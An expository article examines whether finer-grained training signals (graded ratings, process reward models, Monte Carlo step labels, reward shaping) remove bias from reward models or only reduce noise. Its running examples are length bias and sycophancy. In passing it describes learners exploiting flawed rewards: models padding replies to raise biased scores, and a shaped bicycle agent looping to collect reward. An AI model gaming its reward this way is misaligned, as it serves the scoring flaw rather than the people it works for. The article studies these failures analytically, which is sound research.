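# Does a finer-grained training signal remove bias or only smooth it?

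## Bias, noise and granularity in a training signal

Language models learn what counts as good output from a training signal, which consists of labels or scores that people, other models or automatic checkers attach to samples of text. Most of these labels are coarse. A rater reads two replies and picks one, or a program compares the last line of a solution with an answer key. Some labeling errors are random (noise), and others are systematic (bias). Developers often respond by making the labels finer, so that each sentence of a reply or each step of a solution gets its own score. This sometimes removes the bias, but it can also just reduce the noise around it.

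Suppose a team's raters, given two equally correct and useful replies, pick the longer one six times in ten. The team trains a chatbot on those choices, and it starts to ramble. Someone proposes scoring every sentence separately, on the theory that padding will get a low score when it is judged on its own. This may work, depending on how the team gets the sentence scores.

The figures are invented, but the problem is real. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and model judges, found that both slightly preferred longer replies, humans a little more so, though it did not control for quality. Training can magnify this preference. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning with a length-biased reward increased the average reply of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one benchmark.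 A variant that rescaled the reward to discourage length did about as well or better on quality with 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text probably did not improve quality.

### How judgements become scores

People cannot rate every output that a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number. For pairwise preferences the standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, which gives each reply a score r and sets

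P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters pick the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices well will therefore score the longer reply ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher.

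When a task has a checkable answer, developers don't need pairs. Outcome supervision labels a whole solution by its final result, and an outcome reward model learns to predict that label. Process supervision labels each step of the solution, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two on competition mathematics. A program checked the final answers, while human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The answer check has a flaw, which the paper acknowledges. It counts a solution as correct even when bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer, and running the check again will not catch the error.

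The scores have two main uses. In Best-of-N, the developer samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the underlying model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly generates outputs, and an algorithm uses their scores to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Both procedures pass on the reward model's consistent errors. Given a hundred replies of similar quality, Best-of-N with the team's reward model will tend to return a long one. Reinforcement learning can go further, because the model can learn to write replies longer than any the raters saw.

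### Bias and noise

For two equally good replies, the share of raters who choose the longer one ought to be 0.5. The team's estimate of that share can miss for two reasons. Bias is the part of the error that points the same way each time and stays however many labels the team averages. Noise is the part that varies from label to label and shrinks with averaging. The usual measure of total error, the mean squared error, splits cleanly between them:

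mean squared error = bias² + variance.

To see why, write the error as (estimate − its long-run average) + (long-run average − truth), square it, and take the average. The cross term vanishes because the first bracket averages to zero. What remains is the variance, which measures the noise, plus the squared bias. For raters who pick the longer reply 60% of the time, with independent labels:

- 10 labels: 0.10² + 0.24/10 = 0.010 + 0.024 = 0.034
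- 1,000 labels: 0.10² + 0.24/1,000 = 0.010 + 0.00024 ≈ 0.010

(The 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, the variance of a single yes-or-no label.) Using a hundred times as many labels cut the total error by 70% without changing the bias. This is smoothing, which reduces only the noise in a signal. Debiasing moves the average closer to the truth, say from 60% to 53%.

Total error can be a poor way to tell which of these has happened. Ten labels from fair raters have no bias and a mean squared error of 0.025, more than double that of the thousand slanted labels. A team that looked only at total error would keep the slanted labels. That is often a bad choice for training, because an optimiser will exploit any feature that reliably raises the score. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) makes the same distinction in its theory of reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards. Under some cost assumptions, the best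 plan is to buy the cheapest, noisiest annotations and average over many of them. But this holds only if the noise averages to zero, and more averaging does not remove a systematic error in the reward.

Some systematic errors are harmless. If a reward model overrated every reply by two points, the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the Best-of-N winners would not change, because they depend only on differences between scores. Errors do harm when they vary with some feature of the output, such as length. A reward model whose average error is zero can therefore still score long replies too high and short ones too low.

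Calling a signal biased also requires a view of what the truth is. Length is often worth something, since a fuller answer may be better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets what seems the right target: a reward model need not ignore length, but length alone should not change the score when correctness stays fixed. The same paper found that some state-of-the-art reward models overcorrect and penalise verbosity, which is a bias in the opposite direction.

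The raters may not be the main source of the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked both models and people to choose between the versions. The models chose the exaggerated version in 60.1% of cases. The five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices. The paper traces the gap partly to imbalances in the reward models' training data. Where only one of two replies used lists, annotators had picked that one 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn a modest regularity like this into a rule that people would not endorse when comparing a new pair of replies. The team with the rambling chatbot should therefore check its reward model as well as its raters.

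### Four ways to make a signal finer

Granularity is how finely a signal divides what it judges. People use "fine-grained feedback" for at least four different changes.

- More rating levels. A rater can mark A as much better or slightly better than B, or grade each reply from 1 to 5. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to throw this detail away again and keep only which reply won. Meta's Llama 2 used the size of the preference in training, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.
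- More places in the output. The signal scores steps, sentences or single tokens where it used to score the whole. Process supervision belongs here, as does the team's plan for sentence scores.
- More separate qualities. The annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, include a verbosity scale from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose). The rating is relative to what the prompt asked for, so two replies of identical length can get different marks.
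- Probabilities in place of yes or no. The label becomes "60% of raters chose A" where it used to be "A". In mathematics, it can be the share of completions sampled from a step that reach the correct answer, a method known as Monte Carlo estimation.

A finer-grained signal does not always help, even apart from bias. *CoRPO* (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning on ten-point and four-point scales, and the four-point scale gave a steadier and stronger learning signal. The average score on familiar tasks rose from 0.37 to 0.56, but the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

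The four changes offer different opportunities to address bias. A verbosity scale at least identifies the suspected problem, so someone can examine it. A probability of 0.6 contains more information than the label "A" and is less noisy, but if the correct probability is 0.5, the team has only recorded its raters' bias more precisely.

### Derived and fresh labels

The origin of the labels matters more than the type of granularity when judging whether a bias has gone. A derived label is a fine label computed from coarse labels, with no new judgement of the part it scores. A fresh label is a fine label that a person or a model assigns by judging the part itself.

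Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, give a clean example of derived labels. They wanted a score for each short phrase of a reply, because a single score for the whole gives reinforcement learning little to go on and makes its updates noisy. Their training data held only whole-reply preferences. The method cuts a reply wherever a language model's uncertainty about the next token rises above a threshold. The reward model then gives each of the T segments a score r_t, and the reply as a whole gets the average:

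score(reply) = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) / T.

Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these averages, pushing the chosen reply's average above the rejected one's. Raters judge only whole replies, and the segment scores are fitted to reproduce those verdicts as closely as possible, so if the verdicts favour length, the fitted averages will too. This would be a problem for a team that used the method to remove a length bias, but it isn't a flaw in the paper, which aimed to make training easier and more efficient and reports competitive results on three benchmarks.

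Lightman and colleagues had people read each step of a solution, up to the first mistake, and judge whether it was sound. These step labels can contradict the coarse label, which depends only on the final answer. A solution with the correct answer but an unsound third step can get a negative mark at step three, which could not have been derived from the answer key. This new information gives a finer signal a chance to remove an old bias.

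Scores can look fine-grained even when the labels behind them are coarse. The version of an outcome reward model that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as canonical returns a probability of correctness at every token, which is finer than anything a PRM offers. In training, though, every token gets a copy of the same final-answer label, so a 400-token solution has 400 targets from one judgement.

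Some signals mix the two. The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) represents a reply as a set of separate behaviours and learns from preference labels how much weight to give each one. In one experiment, Gemma, a Google model, produced the labels by judging replies against the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Splitting the reward into behaviours made this bias visible but did not remove it, because the weights were still learned from preferences between whole replies.

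New labels aren't guaranteed to remove the bias either. A rater who likes long replies may also like long sentences. Research on educational assessment describes a related problem called the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a piece of work influences the marks on each criterion. The team with the rambling chatbot could get sentence-by-sentence scores by fitting them to the preferences it already has, but this would keep the length bias. It could instead ask raters whether each sentence tells the reader anything they need, which might remove the bias, depending on how well the raters answer.

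### Cost and false reassurance

Fresh labels take a lot of human work. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 practising lawyers who assessed model-written legal work, sometimes by choosing between two outputs and sometimes by scoring one output against a detailed rubric. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. Derived labels need no new human reading, which must be a large part of their appeal.

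The easiest signs to observe when checking whether finer labels worked are closer agreement among raters, less variable scores and smoother training. All three concern noise rather than bias. Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree closely because they have converged on the same surface cue.

In their own data, the pooled signal looked reassuring. The researchers had prompted a model to write each document at three levels of quality, then checked which method recovered the intended order. Individual comparisons favoured the better document only 66.9% of the time. Pooled within each task, they ranked the documents almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the more finely divided rubric scores. However, the better document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker documents at greater length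 and brought back twelve of the lawyers for 300 more judgements. Preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Under a simple model, about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. That estimate is rough, and some of that share may reflect real quality, since a longer legal memo can contain more useful analysis. Averaging more of the original comparisons could not have exposed the problem, because length and intended quality almost always increased together.

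## Where the finer labels come from, and when they must keep the bias

The first check on a finer signal is whether its labels were collected fresh or derived from coarse labels. Derived labels contain no more evidence about the truth than the coarse labels they came from.

Suppose raters pick the longer of two replies 65% of the time. Perhaps the longer replies are somewhat better and 65% is the right figure, or perhaps the replies are equally good and the raters prefer length. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, so anything the team computes from them alone is also the same, whether it is a segment score, a smoothed probability or a rating on a ten-point scale. A computation that is right in one case is therefore wrong in the other. To remove the bias, the team needs information besides the choices to determine which case it is in.

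So derived labels are not guaranteed to remove a bias, and in two common constructions they keep exactly the bias of the coarse labels.

### More rating levels

The clearest theory of why extra rating levels help comes from Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They treat each label Z as a number between 0 and 1. A 1 means that reply A is better, a 0 means that reply B is better, and numbers in between express weaker preferences. The target z is the share of the whole population of language users who would prefer A. They make one assumption about the raters:

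E[Z | prompt, A, B] = z.

Any single label may be far off, but the labels for each pair of replies are right on average, whatever rating scale the raters use. The paper calls this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 article by Francis Galton about a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

The analogy is imperfect because an ox's weight doesn't depend on anyone's taste, whereas the target here is a popular preference. If most people like padding, labels that accurately record this satisfy the assumption. A team that considers this preference an error is using a different standard of truth, under which the assumption can fail.

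The theory also needs a definition of "finer". Liu and colleagues call a fine label Z a *hierarchical expectation* of a coarse label Z′ if one can pair the two so that

Z = E[Z′ | Z].

In other words, a fine label equals the mean coarse label of all the cases given that fine label. Of the comparisons marked 0.75, three quarters would have got a yes on a yes-or-no question. This holds for any rating scale and yes-or-no labels that both meet the assumption.

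Liu and colleagues then compare what a reward model learns from each kind of label. Reward models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for a predicted probability p is

−Z ln p − (1 − Z) ln(1 − p).

Z enters this formula only as a multiplier, so the average loss over many labels depends only on the average of Z. Two scales with the same average Z give every reward model the same average loss, so with unlimited data the same model is best under both.

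The finer scale has an advantage when data is limited. Liu and colleagues express this through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit chance patterns. It is calculated by attaching a random plus or minus sign to each training example, finding the model whose losses line up best with the signs, and averaging the result over many draws. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that a model's loss on new data will be close to its loss on the training data. They prove that the finer labels never increase this complexity, because the fine label has already averaged out some of the coarse label's randomness, leaving less to fit.

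None of this helps if the average is wrong. Drop the assumption, and suppose that for some pair the coarse labels average m, where the truth is z. Averaging both sides of the definition gives

E[Z] = E[ E[Z′ | Z] ] = E[Z′] = m.

The middle step uses the law of total expectation, by which group averages, weighted by group size, average to the overall mean. The fine labels therefore have the same wrong average as the coarse ones. This is an inference from Liu and colleagues' definitions, and they do not state it themselves. Their complexity proof doesn't require the labels to be right on average, so its benefit also applies to biased labels. With finer labels, the reward model can learn the wrong value m from less data.

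Take two equally good replies, so that the correct figure is 0.50, and raters who choose the longer one 65% of the time. Yes-or-no labels average 0.65 and have a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Now give the raters a five-level scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and suppose they mark the longer reply 0.75 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Then

- mean = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65
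- variance = 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015

The finer labels have about a fifteenth of the variance and the same bias, 0.15. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated preference.

| Independent labels | Yes-or-no | Five-level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0375 |
| 100 | 0.0248 | 0.0227 |
| 10,000 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

Neither column can fall below 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. A reward model that fits either set of labels well will overrate the longer reply by the same amount.

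The example assumes a fixed link between the two scales. When people rate on a new scale, they make new judgements, and the average can change. Some raters who pick the longer reply when forced to choose might mark a tie when ties are allowed. If 60% of the five-level labels were ties and 40% were 0.75, the average would be 0.60, and a third of the bias would be gone. This may well happen in practice, but a team would have to measure it.

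The average can also change with the numbers a team assigns to the words. Liu and colleagues discuss a scale on which "slightly better" counts as 0.75, but they use 0.8 in their experiments. They sampled the coarser labels in those experiments from a single reward model's probabilities, so the averages matched by construction. In the example, changing 0.75 to 0.8 would raise the average from 0.65 to 0.68 without any rater changing their mind. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the reply. This would define the scale, but raters would have to predict popular opinion, including any general preference for longer replies.

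The probabilities can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a teacher trains on the original labels, and a student trains on the teacher's probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the student gets less variable labels but learns any bias the teacher has added. They measure the added bias against the average of the original labels. A teacher that reproduced the raters' 65% exactly would add no bias by this measure, but the student would still learn to prefer the longer reply.

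### One score spread over several steps

Splitting a score into steps works differently, because what matters is usually the total over a whole solution. The classic analysis is about reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards along the way so it learns faster. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards leave the best policy (the learner's rule for choosing what to do next) unchanged.

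Their answer uses a potential Φ(s), which can be any number attached to a situation s. In mathematics, s would be a partly written solution. A step from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. Set γ to 1 for simplicity. Over a solution of T steps the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

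Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. If the potential returns to zero whenever a solution ends, the extra rewards on any complete attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). The starting point s₀ is the problem itself, so every attempt at that problem shifts by the same amount. Whichever policy was best before is still best, and attempts that scored too high by mistake keep their advantage.

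Suppose an answer checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The potential is an estimate of the chance of reaching the correct answer, and it starts at 0.5. Attempt A is sound throughout. Attempt B makes an unsound move in step 2 but gets the right answer by luck. Attempt C is sound until a mistake in step 3 leads to a wrong answer. After step 1, the potential is 0.6 for all three. After step 2, it is 0.8 for A and C but 0.3 for B. The score for step 3 includes the checker's 1 or 0.

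| Attempt | Checker | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B (lucky) | 1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| C (late slip) | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

In the row for B, the score drops at step 2, the unsound step, but step 3 adds the same amount back, so B ties with A just as it did under the checker. They would tie even if a mathematician had read step 2 and set the potential by hand, because the potential cancels out whatever its source. Fresh judgements can therefore go into a signal without changing its ranking, so a team also has to check how training combines the step labels. If the team instead ranked solutions by their lowest step score, B would fall behind A.

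Shaping does affect how quickly a learner reaches the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. A good potential helps the learner reach the same best policy sooner, but a poor one can slow learning down.

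Other kinds of extra reward can change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only potential-based additions are certain to preserve the best policy. In one early experiment, an agent meant to learn to ride a bicycle towards a goal instead rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward over and over. Spreading an outcome score carelessly across steps can cause a similar problem. If a team copies a score of 1 onto every step of a correct solution and the algorithm adds up the copies, a three-step solution earns 3 and a ten-step solution earns 10. This introduces a length bias that the answer checker didn't have. Giving each of the T steps a score of 1/T avoids the problem.

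Many systems turn scores into labels by a rule that breaks the telescoping sum. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains a verifier on final answers, so that its score for a partial solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. It then computes the relative change in this score from step to step and uses a threshold to find the first error. Thresholded labels needn't add up to the original outcome, so they may rank solutions differently from the answer key. The labels still depend only on final answers for judgements of correctness, and a different ranking could be worse as easily as better.

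In one case, the coarse and fine signals are provably equivalent. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several solutions to a problem and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that using GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to using it with step rewards in which an opening shared by several solutions gets the average of their outcome rewards. For example, if two solutions share their first forty tokens and one scores 1 and the other 0, their combined effect on those tokens is the same as if both had scored 0.5. The proof assumes a common version of the loss and one update per batch. Under those conditions, replacing the outcome rewards with these step rewards would not change the training.

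### How much outcome labels can teach

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is a theoretical study of whether step labels are worth collecting. It compares how much data a learner needs under outcome and process supervision. In the paper's process setting, the learner receives the true reward for each step of a recorded attempt. In its outcome setting, the learner receives the steps but only the sum of their true rewards.

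Their method fits a step-level reward model whose scores add up, as nearly as possible, to the recorded totals. Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use the fitted scores. For a given policy, the difference between its estimated and true performance is, with high probability, at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √( C × ln(M/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, H the number of steps in each, M the number of candidate reward models and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how much more often the policy reaches any given situation and takes a given action there than happens in the recorded data. The error shrinks towards zero as n grows. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision in this statistical sense, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

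A fitted model could score one step 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low and still get the total right. A new policy might then take only the overrated step. The proof deals with this problem by relying on different attempts passing through the same situation. Suppose two openings lead to the same midpoint, two endings lead away from it, and the data include all four combinations. If the fitted totals are right for all four, both openings must have the same error and both endings must have the opposite error. Any route through the midpoint then gets the right total.

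Language models often lack such midpoints. If each token is a step and the situation is all the text so far, two different openings can never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their analysis to DPO, a method that trains a model directly on preferences. For token-by-token text, their coverage condition essentially reverts to the much more demanding requirement that the data cover whole texts.

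The theorem also does not cover biased labels, because it assumes that each recorded total is the exact sum of the true step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. If graders who like long solutions add 0.02 to the total for every step, and the candidates include a reward function with that bonus, the method will learn step rewards that are each 0.02 too high. The guarantee will then apply to the biased reward instead of the true one, and more data will bring the learner closer to the biased reward.

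Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. They also mention that step feedback can correct a solution that goes wrong in the middle but still reaches the right answer. In their formal setting, the outcome label would already reflect the bad step because it is a sum over all the steps. A real answer key checks only the final answer, so the extra information in human step labels, such as those of Lightman and colleagues, could produce an advantage even with a perfect algorithm. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies how much step labels help a verifier on a fixed budget of examples, likewise treats the labels as correct in both settings.

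### When the argument fails

The argument that a derived signal keeps the bias of the coarse labels applies only when the signal adds no information to them. New information can come from a person who reads each sentence, a program that checks the arithmetic in a step, or a small set of reference labels that shows how far the old labels are off. But it has to concern the error in question. Raters who mark each sentence for grammar provide new labels, but those labels reveal little about padding.

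A small amount of fresh information may also have only a small effect. Suppose a fifth of the labels for the two equally good replies are fresh and unbiased, and the rest are the original choices. If training weights every label equally, the average is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.62. The unbiased value is 0.50, so the bias falls by a fifth, from 0.15 to 0.12.

Pretraining makes it harder to trace where the finer labels come from. A reward model has usually been pretrained on a very large amount of text before it is trained on preferences, and it may give a padded sentence a low score because of something it learned from that text. In principle this could offset some of the raters' bias. It could equally add a bias that the raters never had, as seems to have happened with some of the preferences for jargon and vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Tracing the labels can't show which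 of these happened, so a team would have to test the trained model.

Coarse labels can be enough to remove a bias when the team knows how the errors behave. Suppose raters favour whichever reply they see first, which raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the team shows two equally good replies in both orders, reply A wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is the correct 50%, because the bias reverses when the order does.

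Length bias is harder to remove, since a long reply stays long wherever it appears. The team could assume that every extra hundred words adds a fixed amount to a reply's score and subtract that amount. But the preferences alone can't show how much of the effect of length is bias and how much is the value of a fuller answer, so the team could subtract too much and penalise good long replies. Splitting a reward into separate qualities has the same limitation. A developer could remove the bias by setting the sycophancy weight in *From Constitutions to Control* to zero, but the decision that flattery shouldn't count would come from the developer, not from the preference labels.

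The argument also doesn't cover biases that arise in training. Suppose the raters choose the longer reply 65% of the time, but a reward model trained on a few thousand noisy choices predicts 80%, because length was the easiest pattern to learn. Less noisy labels with the same average might bring the prediction down to 65%. That would reduce the reward model's bias, but it wouldn't bring the prediction down to 50%, because the labels would still contain the raters' own preference for length.

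Training can create a bias even when the step scores are accurate. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of rewarding a step. The advantage of a step is how much it changes the expected final reward, while its Q-value is the expected final reward after taking it. They prove that using the advantage as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For text, where each step only extends what is already there, this is potential-based shaping with the expected reward as the potential. The step scores in the table above are advantages if the table's success estimates are accurate. Q-values carry no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a case where total rewards run from 0 to 1 and the policy that looks best by its Q-values falls short of the true best by at least a third of a point. Using Q-values might favour long solutions. If a solution has an 80% chance of success, a filler step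 that leaves that chance unchanged has an advantage of 0 but a Q-value of 0.8, so adding up the Q-values rewards the model for continuing to write.

Sullivan and Koller found a similar fault in the GRPO objective, which weights steps unevenly depending on how many of the sampled solutions share them. This can make training lower the probability of a high-scoring solution's opening steps. New labels would not have addressed the fault, because it was in the objective. Sullivan and Koller added a correction factor to the objective and left the outcome rewards unchanged. Models trained with the corrected version did better on reasoning benchmarks and reached their peak about twice as fast.

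### When less noise strengthens a bias

Smoothing can make a learner adopt a bias more reliably, because it reduces the noise that sometimes hides the bias. In the example, the raters prefer the longer of two equally good replies. When a learner uses ten yes-or-no labels to work out which reply is better, the longer one comes out ahead about 75% of the time, the two tie about 15% of the time, and the shorter one wins about 10% of the time. With ten of the example's five-level labels, the longer reply comes out ahead unless all ten are ties, which happens about once in 10,000 tries.

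A reward model would learn the preference from either set given thousands of similar pairs, so the difference matters most when labels are scarce. Noise hides real differences in quality as much as it hides the preference, so this is not a reason to keep labels noisy.

Some methods of reducing noise increase bias. A team might ask five raters about each pair and keep only the majority verdict. If each rater independently picks the longer reply 65% of the time, the majority picks it 76% of the time. Using the majority verdict lowers the variance from 0.2275 to 0.18 but raises the bias from 0.15 to 0.26. The calculation for rating levels doesn't apply here because a majority vote discards the size of the majority and so doesn't preserve the average.

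The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning. Noisy scores add random pushes that interfere with the push towards longer replies. Finer scores remove much of this randomness but leave the push towards length, so the training curves could look steadier while the replies get longer sooner.

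## Step labels computed from final answers

In mathematics, an answer key makes coarse labels easy to produce, and developers can compute step labels from these. They usually do this by Monte Carlo estimation, which labels every step of a solution without anyone reading the steps. Several teams have compared the step labels with human judgements, and their experiments show fairly clearly where the labels go wrong.

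### How sampling labels a step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the version that later teams commonly follow. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it like this:

- Cut the solution into steps and keep everything up to the step in question.
- Have a model, called the completer, continue from there to a final answer N separate times.
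- Compare the N answers with the answer key and count the matches, k.

The step then gets one of two labels:

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

soft label = k / N

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 270,000 to competition problems (MATH). They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, and scored a solution by its lowest step score. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B, the chosen answer was correct on 47.0% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. Reinforcement learning with the step scores raised a small model, Mistral-7B, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% with outcome rewards.

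So the labels are useful for getting right answers, but they measure the completer's chance of finishing correctly from a given point, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution that is meant to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. It correctly divides out 3 and 7, but then treats the remaining 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. A competent completer might factor 481 anyway and reach the correct answer, 40, so the wrong step would get a good label. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100.

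A sound step can also get a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer.

### What more completions do

Suppose a step is wrong, so its label should be 0, but each completion from it has a 10% chance of succeeding. The hard label is wrongly positive if at least one completion succeeds. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57 with 8 completions and 1 − 0.9⁶⁴ = 0.999 with 64.

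| Label for the wrong step | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, 8 completions | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Hard, 64 completions | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| Soft, 8 completions | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Soft, 64 completions | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Because the true value is 0, each label's average is its bias, and its standard deviation measures its noise. With 8 completions, the hard label is both very biased and very noisy. It is little better than a coin flip, and sampling again could easily reverse it. With 64 completions, the label has almost no noise but is wrong nearly every time. Extra sampling increases the bias because it gives the completer more chances to recover, and any success counts.

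More completions only smooth the soft label, bringing it closer to 0.10. With a million completions, the developer would know to three decimal places how often this completer recovers from this mistake.

A bias of 0.10 can matter even though 0.10 is still a low score. Suppose the completer also succeeds 10% of the time from a sound step in a much harder problem. That step should be labeled 1, but its soft label also averages 0.10. No threshold can separate the two steps, and neither can more completions from the same completer.

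Wang and colleagues saw some of this when they compared sampled labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions and less accurate beyond that, which the researchers attributed to wrong steps being marked good. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew. That isn't surprising on easy problems, where a good completer rarely fails from a sound step, but it is weaker evidence about hard ones.

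### Hard labels, soft labels and human labels

The most thorough comparison is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each, and sampled eight completions from every step. They dropped all steps after the first one labelled 0, then trained one PRM on the hard labels and another on the soft labels, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained a third PRM on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released.

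To test whether the PRMs could find mistakes, they used *ProcessBench*, a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. Each solution went to three experts at first, and up to five if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, so the benchmark probably leans towards clear-cut mistakes.

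A model under test has to find the same step as the experts. Its score on each dataset is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is its accuracy on solutions that contain an error and b is its accuracy on solutions that don't. A model that approves everything has b = 100% and a = 0, and scores zero.

Averaged over the four datasets, F1 was 40.2 with hard labels, 40.2 with soft labels and 56.5 with human labels. The equal scores for hard and soft labels don't show that granularity made no difference, because the two kinds of label also have different averages. For the wrong step in the example, hard labels average 0.57 and soft labels 0.10, so switching from one to the other changes the bias as well as the noise. Zhang and colleagues also used a different loss function for each. A cleaner test would compare soft labels with the result of a single completion, recorded as 0 or 1, which also averages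 0.10 and differs only in being noisier.

On grade-school problems, the PRM with hard Monte Carlo labels beat the one with human labels, 77.0 to 68.2. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the Monte Carlo PRM scored only 17.9, against 50.7 for the other. It found the error in only 13.2% of the faulty solutions and approved only 28.0% of the correct ones. One would expect this if completers often fail to reach the right answer from sound steps on hard problems and sometimes recover from wrong ones.

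Requiring more successes for a good label does not fix this. If the developer requires two successes out of eight instead of one, the wrong step in the example gets a good label 19% of the time, down from 57%. But a sound step with a 30% success rate now gets a bad label 26% of the time, up from 6%. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths on three million samples, and results got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds.

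Another experiment compared three sources of labels. One source, the model judge, was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that read each solution and assessed every step. Best-of-8 accuracy is the share of correct final answers, averaged over seven test sets.

| Source of step labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
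| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

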